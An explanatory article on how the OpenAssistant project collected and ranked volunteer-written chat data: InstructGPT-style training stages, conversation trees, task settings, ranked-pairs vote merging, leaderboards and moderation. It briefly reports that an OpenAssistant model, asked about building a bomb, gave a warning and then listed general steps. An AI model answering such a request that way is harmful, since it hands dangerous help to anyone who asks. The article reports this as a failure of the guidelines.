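# How OpenAssistant Collected Chat Training Data from Volunteers

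## What OpenAssistant set out to collect

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected conversations for training an open chat assistant. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for machine learning, ran the project from December 2022 to late 2023. Contributors to its website wrote the questions and the answers, then reviewed and ranked one another's messages. The conversations went online under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse them. The project's design followed a training method that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published in March 2022.

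### The three training stages

A large language model learns to predict the next word, mostly from web pages. That training alone makes a poor assistant, because continuing a web page is different from carrying out a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of instruction-following models named InstructGPT. People contribute something different to each of the method's three stages.

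In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to a range of prompts, and the language model trains further on these demonstrations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Across the three training stages, most prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. People seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so the contractors also wrote prompts for training the first InstructGPT version. OpenAssistant had no customers, so it would start with the same shortage of prompts.

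The second stage needs rankings. A contractor sees between four and nine replies that the model has produced to one prompt and orders them from best to worst. From these orderings OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that people are likely to prefer. The training works on pairs: a ranking of four replies contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair it reduces the quantity

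−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the reply the contractor preferred, r₂ the score of the other, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores the preferred reply gets a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If it leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score means nothing except in comparison with another. OpenAI's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

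The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for departing from the SFT model discourages replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts in this stage, and nobody had to write or rank anything new.

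Training with a few tens of thousands of prompts produced a large gain. OpenAI's raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this preference chiefly reflected the taste of their own labellers and researchers. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, although OpenAI had found them through the same vendors.

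### Why open data was scarce

Researchers outside the large companies could read about the training method but lacked the data to use it. Human feedback is expensive to produce, and the companies that paid for it often kept it to themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presents the project's dataset, described research on the subject as largely confined to a few laboratories with the money for large-scale training and data collection.

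Language models wrote most of the open instruction datasets of the time. An early example, Self-Instruct, contains 82,612 prompts with completions, all self-generated, according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). Stanford's Alpaca and the GPT4All project also got their data by querying a model. Vicuna, a chatbot from early 2023, used instructions from people and replies written by a language model.

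Kilcher and colleagues objected that such data lack complexity and creativity because the generating procedure starts from a fixed list of instruction types. The objection applies more to Self-Instruct and Alpaca than to Vicuna, whose requests were thought up by people. It also rests on how the datasets were made, not on measurements of what models learn from them. The OpenAssistant team later included half of the Vicuna set in the training data for one of its models. Still, human-written replies were in short supply.

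### The founders and their sponsors

OpenAssistant began shortly after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, according to the AI news site The Decoder. An early project page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, described the participants as a group of communities around two servers on the chat platform Discord, one belonging to LAION and the other to Yannic Kilcher, who runs a YouTube channel on machine learning. The code repository was still called Open-Chat-GPT at that point.

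LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, was already known for its free image datasets. Hahn's *OpenAssistant*, a report for the German technology outlet heise, credits them with making the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) portrays LAION as the passion project of Christoph Schuhmann, who taught physics and computer science at a German school and worked with a small team of volunteers. The image datasets paired pictures and captions that were already on the web, but for OpenAssistant, LAION had to ask thousands of strangers to write something new.

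Four people founded OpenAssistant. According to LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers*, Andreas Köpf led the technical work and Schuhmann the organisation; the other two were Kilcher and Huu Nguyen of the AI firm Ontocord. On 5 February 2023, all four signed a public call for contributors, *We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023), which advertised the project as "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT".

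Redmond AI provided computing power to train the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face, the site where most open models and datasets are published, provided computing power to run them. Weights & Biases contributed its software for managing machine-learning experiments, and LAION gave legal advice. None of this support paid for messages. Kilcher and colleagues thank the volunteers in their acknowledgements for working without any financial incentive.

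### The plan

Two slide decks, which LAION's *Presentations* lists under December 2022 and January 2023, record the founders' plans. The earlier one, OpenAssistant's *Vision & Roadmap*, has a slide that reads "We follow InstructGPT". In it, the founders estimated that they needed about 50,000 human demonstrations, almost four times the 13,000 or so prompts in OpenAI's first stage, but did not show how they reached that figure. They planned for the assistant to run on consumer hardware and later to search the web and operate other software. The deck lists "gamification" as one of the project's main efforts, meaning leaderboards and similar features to make the work more fun. The founders wanted a first version in January 2023, "while we still have momentum".

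The second deck, OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, shows the plan as of 4 January (MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version worth releasing). It requires conversations in which one participant has a task in mind and the other tries to fulfil it, which rules out small talk. The person with the task could clarify the request, add to it or change their mind during the conversation.

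Contributors would write the next message of a conversation, label a message, or rank several replies by quality. In the deck's example, a chess pupil asks for the best move, and the possible replies include a bare opening move, "e4", and a question about the state of the game. A ranking records which of these a contributor finds more useful, which a single model answer cannot show.

People could do this work through a website or a Discord bot, which would send tasks by direct message. Both would use one central system that handed out tasks, stored results and kept the leaderboards. The planned opening date was 15 January.

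In the README, the introductory page of its code repository, OpenAssistant set a goal of collecting more than 50,000 prompts with replies. To motivate the community, the organisers planned a leaderboard showing progress and the most active users, and small branded gifts ("swag") for top contributors. They wanted to keep spam, abuse and personal information out of the training data, and they planned to collect several independent votes on each ranking because some users might be unreliable or malicious.

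The second training stage described in the README closely followed OpenAI's procedure. A model would produce several completions for each prompt, volunteers would rank them, and the rankings would train a reward model. After RLHF, the improved model would produce new completions, and the cycle would repeat.

The project departed from this plan. Volunteers mostly ranked replies that other volunteers had written, and Kilcher and colleagues report that the project trained its reward models on those rankings. It did so for convenience, because the site was already collecting them for quality control, spam filtering and selecting subsets. LAION had already described this arrangement in its developer guide, which mentioned ranking model output only as a future possibility. As a result, the reward models had to score model-generated replies after learning from differences between human ones.

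The separation was not complete. Models wrote 8,576 of the 161,443 messages in the first dataset. The sample message on its dataset card, the page where OpenAssistant documents the files, is a reply by an early OpenAssistant model and is ranked like any other. OpenAssistant also used outside data for at least one of the reward models it released. The training mix it lists for that model combines the project's own data with a tenth of a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, among other sources.

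### Trees, threads and the two roles

OpenAssistant needed several replies to the same message, both to have more demonstrations and to have replies to rank. It therefore stored its data as conversation trees instead of ordinary chat logs, in which each message has only one successor. A conversation tree consists of an initial prompt and all the replies that branch from it, directly or through other replies. Messages along each branch alternate between the prompter, who asks, and the assistant, who answers. Volunteers wrote for both roles.

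The documentation for OpenAssistant's second dataset, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, gives a small example of a message tree. The initial prompt is a question about why we can't divide by 0, and two assistant replies explain why in different words. Under the second reply, a prompter remarks that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and another assistant reply explains what those are. The documentation shows these five messages and leaves out others in the tree.

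A thread is one path through the tree from the initial prompt to a later message. The prompt, the second explanation, the remark about irrational numbers and the final answer form a thread of four messages, which reads as a single conversation. The same prompt and the first explanation form another thread.

One tree can provide data for two training stages. LAION's *Data Schemas* defines a text-generation example as a thread plus the next message, and a ranking example as a thread plus several candidate messages in order of preference. The division question therefore yields two demonstrations for SFT, one for each explanation. Once volunteers have ranked the explanations, it also yields a comparison for the reward model. In SFT, Kilcher and colleagues trained their models to predict only the assistant's messages, with the prompter's messages as context.

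### From the first message to the last release

Collection started roughly on schedule. The oldest message in the released data dates from the evening of 16 January 2023, one day after the planned opening. The first dataset, OASST1, came out on 15 April with the first OpenAssistant models and contains data collected through the website up to 12 April. On the release day, team member Stanley (2023) said it contained over 50,000 pairs of instructions and responses in several languages, which would meet the README's goal after three months of collection.

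The data is licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, although Stanley's post calls the licence a Creative Commons one. Köpf added the licence file to the repository of OpenAssistant's *oasst1* (2023) that same day. The paper on the dataset later appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* reports that the team could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderation. The website accepted messages for a short while afterwards, and the final dataset includes messages up to 5 November. Köpf made the first commit to the repository for OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023) on 24 December, and the dataset was again licensed under Apache 2.0.

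| | OASST1 | OASST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | 12 April 2023 | 5 November 2023 |
| Released | April 2023 | December 2023 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Conversation trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Trees ready for export | 10,364 | 13,854 |

The two sets overlap because OASST2 also covers collection from the first day. Most trees in both sets contain only an initial prompt, which is why the last row is so much smaller than the one above it. Collection slowed after the first three months, which brought in about 161,000 messages, and the following seven months added a net 47,000.

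## How volunteers built and ranked a conversation

OpenAssistant's volunteers built conversations one message at a time, and a different person could do each step. Kilcher and colleagues report that volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks to produce the first dataset.

### One step at a time

Volunteers did five kinds of task: writing an initial prompt, replying as the prompter, replying as the assistant, labelling a message and ranking assistant replies. They could choose a kind or let the site pick one at random, with better odds for the kinds the trees needed most at that moment.

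This design suits a project whose volunteers can leave at any time. A live chat between two people ends when one of them goes offline. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer who wrote one good answer and never returned still left a complete message that others could review, rank and reply to. The project lost only the tasks that person had left open, which the published settings capped at eight per person within five minutes.

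This approach reduced continuity because the volunteer who wrote a follow-up question often had no part in the earlier messages. In the instruction page for this task, *Providing an initial prompt or user reply*, LAION tells volunteers that they are imitating the user who wrote the earlier prompt and should look for a question that might naturally arise. Volunteers therefore had to guess what a stranger would want to know next, and invent what a real user would know after misunderstanding an answer or trying the advice and failing.

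### From a prompt to a growing tree

A tree began with a prompt. In one prompt dated 5 February 2023, from the first dataset, a volunteer asked for a short introduction to the economic term "monopsony" (a market with only one buyer), with examples from the labour market and references to research.

Several volunteers first reviewed each new prompt. They judged whether it was spam or broke the rules, and could also rate qualities such as creativity. The published settings require three reviews and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. If the score is the share of reviewers in favour, two approvals out of three were enough. When a prompt failed, the software aborted its tree.

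An accepted prompt entered the prompt lottery. Writing prompts was very popular and answering them took longer, so without a limit the site would soon have had far more prompts than its volunteers could answer. It therefore drew prompts from the lottery at random and let only a fixed number of conversation trees grow at once. It also stopped offering the prompt-writing task when too many prompts were under review or in the lottery.

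In the first dataset, 52,159 trees, or 78%, were prompts still waiting in the lottery. With one writing task and three reviews each, they would have taken about 209,000 tasks, a third of all the work volunteers did. They produced no demonstrations and no replies to rank, but they may still have been useful because RLHF needs prompts without human replies.

Once a prompt won the lottery, its tree entered the growing state and the site began to request replies. A volunteer replying as the assistant saw the conversation so far, with a text field below it. LAION's *Providing an assistant reply* tells the volunteer to play the chatbot and address the request as well as possible. This was the most laborious task. To answer the monopsony prompt well, for example, a volunteer has to search for research as well as define the term. But many volunteers told the organisers that they enjoyed this task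 most because the topics varied so much. The site also awarded more points for it.

Replying as the prompter was easier. The volunteer saw an assistant's answer and could ask for clarification, change the original request, ask another question or change the subject. Kilcher and colleagues set no strict quality requirements for these messages and cared more about their variety.

Reviewers also checked replies. They saw the thread up to the reply under review, which the site highlighted, and a list of questions about it. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* tells reviewers to skip a reply if they can't determine whether its facts are right. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it also means that a specialised answer has to wait for reviewers who can check it. For prompter replies, the site requested the full set of labels only one time in ten and otherwise requested only the mandatory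 ones.

### Ranking and the end of a tree

A tree stopped growing when it reached its target size or another limit, and its replies then had to be ranked. The ranking page showed a conversation followed by at least two assistant replies, and the volunteer dragged the replies into order from best to worst. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* asks volunteers to compare every reply, not just pick the best and worst. Volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which a ranking alone can't show.

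Volunteers could skip ranking too. Four declined to rank the replies to the monopsony prompt, while one declined to write a reply to it. The finished data still includes that tree.

Kilcher and colleagues describe the process in simplified form, with review, growing, end and aborted states. The software had more, and LAION's technical documentation page *Get Message Tree State* lists ten, including the lottery, ranking and "ready for export", the state of a finished tree. Trees that had to wait for rankers went into a ranking backlog. Whenever a tree finished or dropped out, the site activated one from the backlog if fewer than 20 ranking tasks were active in the tree's language.

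Trees that left the process early entered one of two states. A tree became "aborted low grade" if reviewers rejected its initial prompt, and "halted by moderator" if a moderator stopped it or if the software stopped it because too many people had skipped replying.

### The settings and the work behind one tree

The organisers could change the rules of growth without rewriting the software. The main settings that Kilcher and colleagues published are these:

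| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trees active at once | at most 100 |
| Initial prompts under review | at most 100 |
| Prompts waiting in the lottery, per language | at most 1,000 |
| Reviews per message | 3 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.6 |
| Replies per message | at most 2 |
| Prompter replies per assistant reply | 1 |
| Depth of a tree | at most 5 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Rankings required | 3 |

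These values did not apply throughout the collection period. The lottery limit would allow 35,000 waiting prompts across the 35 languages of the first dataset, well below the 52,159 that had accumulated, so the limit was probably looser or absent at first. The organisers had also imagined larger trees. The tree in LAION's January 2023 slide deck, *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, has 12 messages, including four prompter replies. Early volunteers also used a less polished version of the web pages.

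Under the published settings, a tree could reach its target of nine messages as follows. One volunteer writes a prompt, and two others answer it as the assistant. Each answer receives one prompter reply, and each prompter reply receives two further answers. Every message needs three reviews. The tree has three pairs of alternative assistant replies, one under the initial prompt and one under each prompter reply, and three volunteers rank each pair.

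| Part of the tree | Writing tasks | Reviews | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Assistant replies to it | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompter replies | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Assistant replies to those | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 9 |

This tree takes 45 tasks, and only a fifth of them are writing tasks. Rejected messages would add to the total, since volunteers have to replace them.

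The tree yields six assistant replies as demonstrations for SFT, but only three comparisons for a reward model. One OpenAI ranking of four replies gave six comparisons. Those six reflected one person's judgement, while each OpenAssistant comparison combined the judgements of three people.

Trees in the released data came close to the target size on average. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees in the first dataset as complete, and these contain 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 per tree.

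### Rules for prompts and replies

Thousands of people writing as one assistant would produce a very uneven character without common rules. LAION's *Guidelines* sets these out for each task.

Volunteers writing as the assistant had to be polite even to rude users and present only facts that credible sources had verified, unless the user wanted something else. They had to say when information was unverified. On risky subjects such as medicine, law or chemistry, they had to warn of the dangers, say that language models make mistakes and advise the user to consult a professional before acting. When a user wanted an opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. They also had to leave out things the assistant could not know, such as the current weather.

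LAION told volunteers not to paste text from elsewhere without editing it, and named ChatGPT as one such source. Reviewers were also instructed to penalise any answer that a language model generated. Their instructions mention ZeroGPT, a program for detecting such text, but warn that detectors can wrongly flag human writing.

LAION mainly wanted varied prompts. It wanted requests from real life, including questions people might otherwise take to a search engine or a specialist, and a mix of straightforward questions and ones without a clear answer. It asked writers to vary their phrasing, their politeness and the amount of background they gave, and not to submit near-copies of their own earlier prompts. LAION also ruled out attempts to override the assistant's purpose and requests the assistant could only refuse. This kept harmful material out of the data but gave volunteers fewer chances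 to demonstrate a good refusal.

Kilcher and colleagues drew on informed consent, the medical principle that a doctor explains a treatment's risks and the patient decides, for how the assistant should handle dangerous requests. They wanted it to explain the dangers and its own weaknesses, such as a tendency to make things up, and to refuse only illegal or highly inappropriate requests rather than whole categories of questions.

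LAION's *Examples* includes model answers to risky requests. One user wants help with fractal wood burning, a craft that sends high-voltage current through wood. The answer explains how a mistake can be fatal and recommends safer ways to get the same pattern, but does not forbid the project. Another user, in Ethiopia, has a broken leg and wants to make a cast. The assistant urges the user to see a doctor and mentions an organisation that provides free care, but still offers to help with the cast.

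The right answer could also depend on earlier messages. In one example, a user asks which European countries offer assisted suicide and receives a factual list. In another, someone who has just said they feel worthless asks the same question, and the assistant expresses concern and offers a crisis line number instead. The site showed volunteers the whole thread partly because someone who read only the last message would miss this difference.

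Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed the guidelines very consistently, but one sample reply in their appendix is a clear exception. Asked about building a bomb, an OpenAssistant model gave a warning and then listed general steps. The warning fits the pattern of informed consent, but the assistant should have refused the request. A model can evidently learn to warn people without learning when a warning is not enough.

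### Long and short answers

LAION wanted concise replies with some further detail related to the request. It told rankers not to order replies by length, and to penalise those that buried the requested information under unnecessary detail.

The page for writing replies, by contrast, had a progress bar below the text field, which Kilcher and colleagues say they added to encourage longer messages. The two aims are compatible if the bar mainly discouraged one-line answers. But the bar filled up as volunteers wrote more, and there was no similar gauge for accuracy or relevance, so a volunteer with a complete answer in two sentences had a reason to add a third.

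### Merging the rankings

Rankers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first and set aside their personal beliefs. A reply that admitted to not knowing the answer belonged below a correct one but above a false one. Missing warnings and poor formatting also lowered a reply's rank.

Even with these rules, people disagreed, and the dataset needed a single order for each set of replies. Kilcher and colleagues merged the individual rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It has four steps:

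1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers prefer one to the other.
2. Sort the winning preferences by strength, with the most widely shared first.
3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from each winner to its loser, but skip any arrow that would close a circle.
4. Find the reply that no arrow points to, put it at the top of the final order and remove it. Repeat this until no replies are left.

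In the paper's example, two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third prefers B, A, C. All three place A and B above C, so the arrows from A to C and from B to C come first. A beats B by two votes to one, which adds an arrow from A to B. The arrows don't form a circle. No arrow points to A, so it ranks first, followed by B and then C.

The skipping rule matters when the majorities contradict one another. Suppose seven people rank three replies: three choose the order A, B, C; two choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. Then A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. Every reply loses to another, so there is no obvious winner. Ranked pairs keeps the two stronger results and skips the weakest, C's win over A, which gives the order A, B, C even though four of the seven people preferred C to A.

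With only three voters, the method can't settle such a circle by strength. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of its three arrows, so three people supply at most six agreements. Each arrow needs two for a majority, so all three results must be two to one. The outcome then depends on the order in which the software happens to process the ties.

This problem disappears under the published limit of two replies per message, because two replies form a single pair and can't create a circle. Ranked pairs then amounts to a majority vote. Three rankings always produce a winner, but the merged order is the same whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, so a reward model trained on that order alone gets the same signal from a narrow preference as from a unanimous one.

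## Points, peer review and moderation

OpenAssistant's organisers used points to encourage careful work. Volunteers ranked one another's replies, and these rankings also affected the writers' scores. The organisers relied on reviewers and a much smaller group of moderators to remove unusable material.

### What earned points

Volunteers earned points for each task they finished, with more points for types of task that took more effort. The points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A newcomer in March had little hope of catching the January volunteers on the all-time board but could still top the daily one. Volunteers also rose through levels as they earned points. Kilcher and colleagues mention that people at high levels might in future get first access to the more engaging tasks.

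Volunteers who wrote assistant replies could gain many additional points later if other volunteers judged that the replies weren't spam and ranked them highly. Writers could also lose points if reviewers labelled their replies as spam or other users voted them down.

LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, a page of technical documentation, lists the counts that the site kept for each user beside the total score:

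| Contribution | Counts of work done | Counts that depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompts | Prompts written | Prompts accepted |
| Prompter replies | Replies written | Replies accepted |
| Assistant replies | Replies written | Replies accepted; replies ranked first, second and third |
| Labels | Simple and full sets of labels | None |
| Rankings | Rankings completed | "Good" rankings |

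The page doesn't give weights for these counts or define a good ranking. If a good ranking was one that agreed with the merged order, volunteers could do well by guessing other people's preferences, even when their own differed.

The published limit was two replies per message, so no reply could come third. The count of third places probably dates from when the organisers wanted larger trees.

The only listed measure of labeling was the number of labels a volunteer had completed. It did not show whether the labels were right, although the project depended on them to decide which messages to keep.

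### The dispute over the scores

Contributors argued about the scoring in the discussion forum of the project's code repository. One complained that some people cared only about their score and chose whichever tasks earned the most points. Another pointed out that the project needed assistant replies and labels more than it needed prompts.

A maintainer then cut the weight of initial prompts to 0.1, so ten prompts counted as much as one contribution with a weight of 1. OpenAssistant counted 44,550 prompts waiting in the lottery in the second dataset, down from 52,159 in the first. The lower weight may have contributed to the drop, but so may the limit on waiting prompts, and volunteers were also using up prompts by growing them into trees.

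Another contributor thought the labelling task had a bigger problem. Volunteers apparently earned the same number of points for labelling a reply whether they had checked every claim in it or just decided that it sounded right. Careful reviewers therefore earned fewer points per hour, and the contributor feared that the project would encourage an assistant to lie convincingly.

The list of counts supports this criticism, since it includes finished labels but not their accuracy. LAION did instruct reviewers to research the facts and skip any reply they couldn't judge. But the list has no count for skipped tasks, so reviewers apparently earned no points for skipping.

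Having three reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently misses a certain error one time in five, at least two of the three will miss it about one time in ten. But an error that fools anyone who doesn't look it up will get through every time if all three reviewers are too rushed to check.

The same contributor argued that the scoring discouraged effort late in a conversation because more people would see a message near the start of a tree. The site showed the preceding conversation with every task. In the nine-message tree described earlier, each of the first two assistant replies therefore reappeared in 15 later tasks (three writing tasks, nine reviews and three rankings), while the last replies reappeared in none. Volunteers could vote on any message they saw, so an early reply had many more chances to attract votes, even though early and late messages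 got equal numbers of reviews and rankings.

Contributors suggested several remedies. One was a separate leaderboard for each kind of task, though its proposer admitted that this might lead people to specialise even more. Another was to award points for assistant replies only after reviewers had approved them, so that writers would try to get everything right while reviewers looked for mistakes. Its proposer saw that a badly designed version would teach reviewers to give low ratings. Someone would then have to check the reviewers, which would only move the problem elsewhere.

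A third proposal was to continually adjust the points based on where the project most needed help. The site already used a similar method when it randomly chose tasks.

A maintainer replied that every task except writing initial prompts brought trees closer to completion, and that good assistant replies were the most valuable contribution. Scoring those replies fairly would be like grading essays and would require an AI with human-level general intelligence. The project used ranking as a basic, imperfect proxy for quality.

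Ranking is imperfect partly because it compares each reply only with the others under the same message. A poor reply can therefore rank first under one message while a very good reply ranks second under another. Two writers who put in the same effort can receive different rewards depending on who else answered.

Kilcher and colleagues report no experiment that compares volunteers who saw the leaderboard with volunteers who did not. The large number of finished tasks doesn't show how much the leaderboard contributed, because publicity and the general excitement about ChatGPT also helped the project. It also doesn't show whether competition made the work better or worse.

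### What reviewers judged

In shortened form, LAION's guidelines define the labels as follows:

| Label | What the reviewer judged |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is the message unrelated to the previous one, or an unlikely way to start a conversation? |
| Bad reply | Does the reply fail to address the request, ignore relevant parts of it or contain false information? |
| Wrong language | Is the message in a language other than the intended one, without a request for that? |
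| Not appropriate | Does the prompt lack a clear request? |
| Personal information | Could non-public details identify the user or another private person? |
| Hate speech | Does the message express prejudice against a legally protected group? |
| Sexual content | Does the message contain or request sexually explicit material? |
| Quality | How well does the message follow the guidelines, above all on accuracy and helpfulness? |
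| Creativity | Is the message ordinary or creative? |
| Humour | Is the message serious or humorous? |
| Politeness | Is the message rude or polite? |
| Violence | Is the message violent or harmless? |

The last five are five-point scales, and the others are yes-or-no questions. For hate speech, LAION referred reviewers to the law of Germany, the UK, the US or their own country, so the protected groups could depend on where the reviewer lived. Volunteers could add labels to any message on the site, even while doing another task.

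LAION asked reviewers to fill in the other labels where they could, even for spam, because each label might help improve a model. Kilcher and colleagues count 461,292 quality ratings in the first dataset. That is about 2.9 per message, close to the three reviews that the published settings require.

The released files contain averages of the reviewers' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample message on the OASST2 documentation page has a quality score of 0.416 from three reviewers, which could come from one rating of 0.25 and two of 0.5. All three reviewers answered no to the spam question, and the message passed review.

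Its quality score is below the middle of the scale and below the acceptance threshold of 0.6, so messages can't have needed an average quality rating of 0.6 to be accepted. Review therefore seems to have mainly filtered out spam and rule-breaking. Anyone who wants only the best messages has to select them by rating or rank.

### Automatic removal and moderators

The software removed messages when several users marked them as spam. Messages that reviewers had labelled as hate speech, sexual content or another breach of the guidelines went to human moderators.

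Kilcher and colleagues also published two settings for automatic moderation. The software deleted a reply after its fifth red flag, or aborted the whole tree if the flagged message was the initial prompt. It also halted a tree when more than 25 people skipped replying to the same message.

The second setting kept volunteers from repeatedly seeing the same unanswerable request. But volunteers may skip a good specialised question because they don't know the answer. A rule based only on the number of skips can't distinguish such a question from a badly written one, so it may have removed some of the hard requests that LAION had asked for.

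Users could also report messages to the moderators, on the site or on the project's Discord server. There were few moderators for thousands of contributors, and the Trollboard helped them decide whose messages to review. It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. A moderator could start near the top and read through a user's messages without waiting for each one to be reported.

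Moderators still had to read a user's messages, because a high position on the Trollboard didn't prove bad intent. If the Trollboard used plain totals, a volunteer with thousands of ordinary messages could collect more down-votes than someone who had posted ten abusive ones. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but don't report how many users it exposed or how often it led moderators to the wrong person.

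Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, and the decision was theirs alone. Deleting everything is a quick way to clean up after someone has flooded the site with spam. It also wastes other volunteers' work, because the replies below a deleted message must be deleted too, even if they are good.

### How much the project rejected

Deleted messages stayed in the database with a mark. OpenAssistant later published them together with the messages that had failed review, which allows other researchers to study what the project removed. The counts for OASST2 are:

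| | Number | Share of the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trees aborted for low quality | 1,708 | 2.4% of trees |
| Trees halted by a moderator or the software | 3,089 | 4.4% of trees |
| Rejected or deleted messages | 19,296 | 9.3% of messages |

Only 5,414 of the 19,296 messages carry the deletion mark. The other 13,882 failed review without being deleted.

These figures don't measure how many volunteers behaved badly. OpenAssistant notes that a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion, so the rejected messages can include a good Spanish answer submitted as English. The number of halted trees is also a poor measure of the moderators' workload, because it includes trees that the software halted.

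OpenAssistant's own statistics list 4,376 deleted messages in the file of finished trees, although the project describes that file as free of spam and deleted messages. Of the file's 135,174 messages, 129,517 count as accepted. The ready-made training and validation sets add up to the same 135,174 messages, so anyone who uses them should first check each message's review result and deletion mark.

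### Text copied from ChatGPT

Volunteers earned the most points for writing assistant replies, but these also took the most work, so it was tempting to have ChatGPT write them. Using ChatGPT's replies would have undermined the purpose of a human-written dataset. LAION also warned reviewers that using chatbot replies often violated the provider's terms of service.

The organisers banned users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. They also searched for and removed messages containing telltale phrases. Kilcher and colleagues give the examples "as a large language model" and "knowledge cutoff after September 2021".

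A phrase search catches only careless copying. ChatGPT may mention being a language model when it declines a request, but it usually would not in a recipe or code. A user could also delete any such mention before submitting the rest.

The search could also flag innocent writers, because someone following LAION's rule about warnings on risky subjects might well begin a warning with "as a large language model".

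The organisers could also use other users' votes to find copied text. Kilcher and colleagues say the votes helped remove generic, low-quality replies, some of which a model may have written. Voting works best against poor machine text, because a fluent and accurate answer from ChatGPT would probably attract up-votes and good ranks, and earn points for its poster.

OpenAssistant marked the messages that its own models had written as synthetic and recorded the model's name, so users of the data can exclude these messages. Text that a volunteer secretly pasted isn't marked. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could not remove all of it, though they don't estimate how much remains, and that users may need to filter the dataset further.

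### Testing moderation with a toxicity classifier

Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. They ran it on messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which make up over 83% of the first dataset.

They began by comparing the program's scores with the volunteers' labels for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages in a sample of 115,153 messages. Each label correlated with at least one Detoxify category, and each Detoxify category correlated with at least one label. The label for inappropriate messages is hard to compare with toxicity scores because LAION defined it for prompts as the lack of a clear request, and a vague prompt can be friendly.

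For the main test, Kilcher and colleagues compared 3,422 messages that reviewers or moderators had removed with 71,359 that had stayed in the dataset. They left out unfinished trees because moderation might still remove messages from them. These are the average scores:

| Detoxify category | Deleted messages | Retained messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
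| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

Deleted messages score higher in every toxicity category, with the widest gap for sexually explicit text. Kilcher and colleagues take this as evidence that moderation was effective. The scores show at least that the process removed toxic messages more often than harmless ones, as one would expect when reviewers had specific labels for hate speech and sexual content.

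The percentages are average scores, not shares of toxic messages. An average of 4.625% could come from a few very abusive messages among many with scores near zero. Most deleted messages were probably not toxic. Kilcher and colleagues list other possible reasons for deletion, including factual errors, bad grammar and the removal of an earlier message in the same thread. They conclude that a program like Detoxify cannot decide by itself which messages belong in the dataset.

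The low average toxicity score for retained messages also doesn't show that the answers among them are true, because Detoxify scores a message's language and doesn't check its claims against any source. A polite reply that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine would get a low score, and a correct answer that quotes an insult could get a high one.

Measuring how well reviewers caught those errors would require specialists to check a random sample of accepted answers against reliable sources. Kilcher and colleagues report no such check. This leaves the contributor's worry about hasty labelling unanswered, because a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss errors in replies that are well written and friendly.

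## Who took part, in which languages, and how useful the data was

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OASST1. They wrote about 153,000 of the dataset's messages, an average of 11 each, and models wrote the rest. Including reviews and rankings, each volunteer did about 46 tasks on average.

Kilcher and colleagues report that participation was very uneven, and they expect the data to over-represent the values and interests of the most active volunteers. These volunteers could influence the data both by writing many replies and by judging many written by others. The OASST2 files include a user ID for each message, so researchers can measure how unevenly people contributed and limit how much each person adds to a training set.

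### The volunteers who answered the survey

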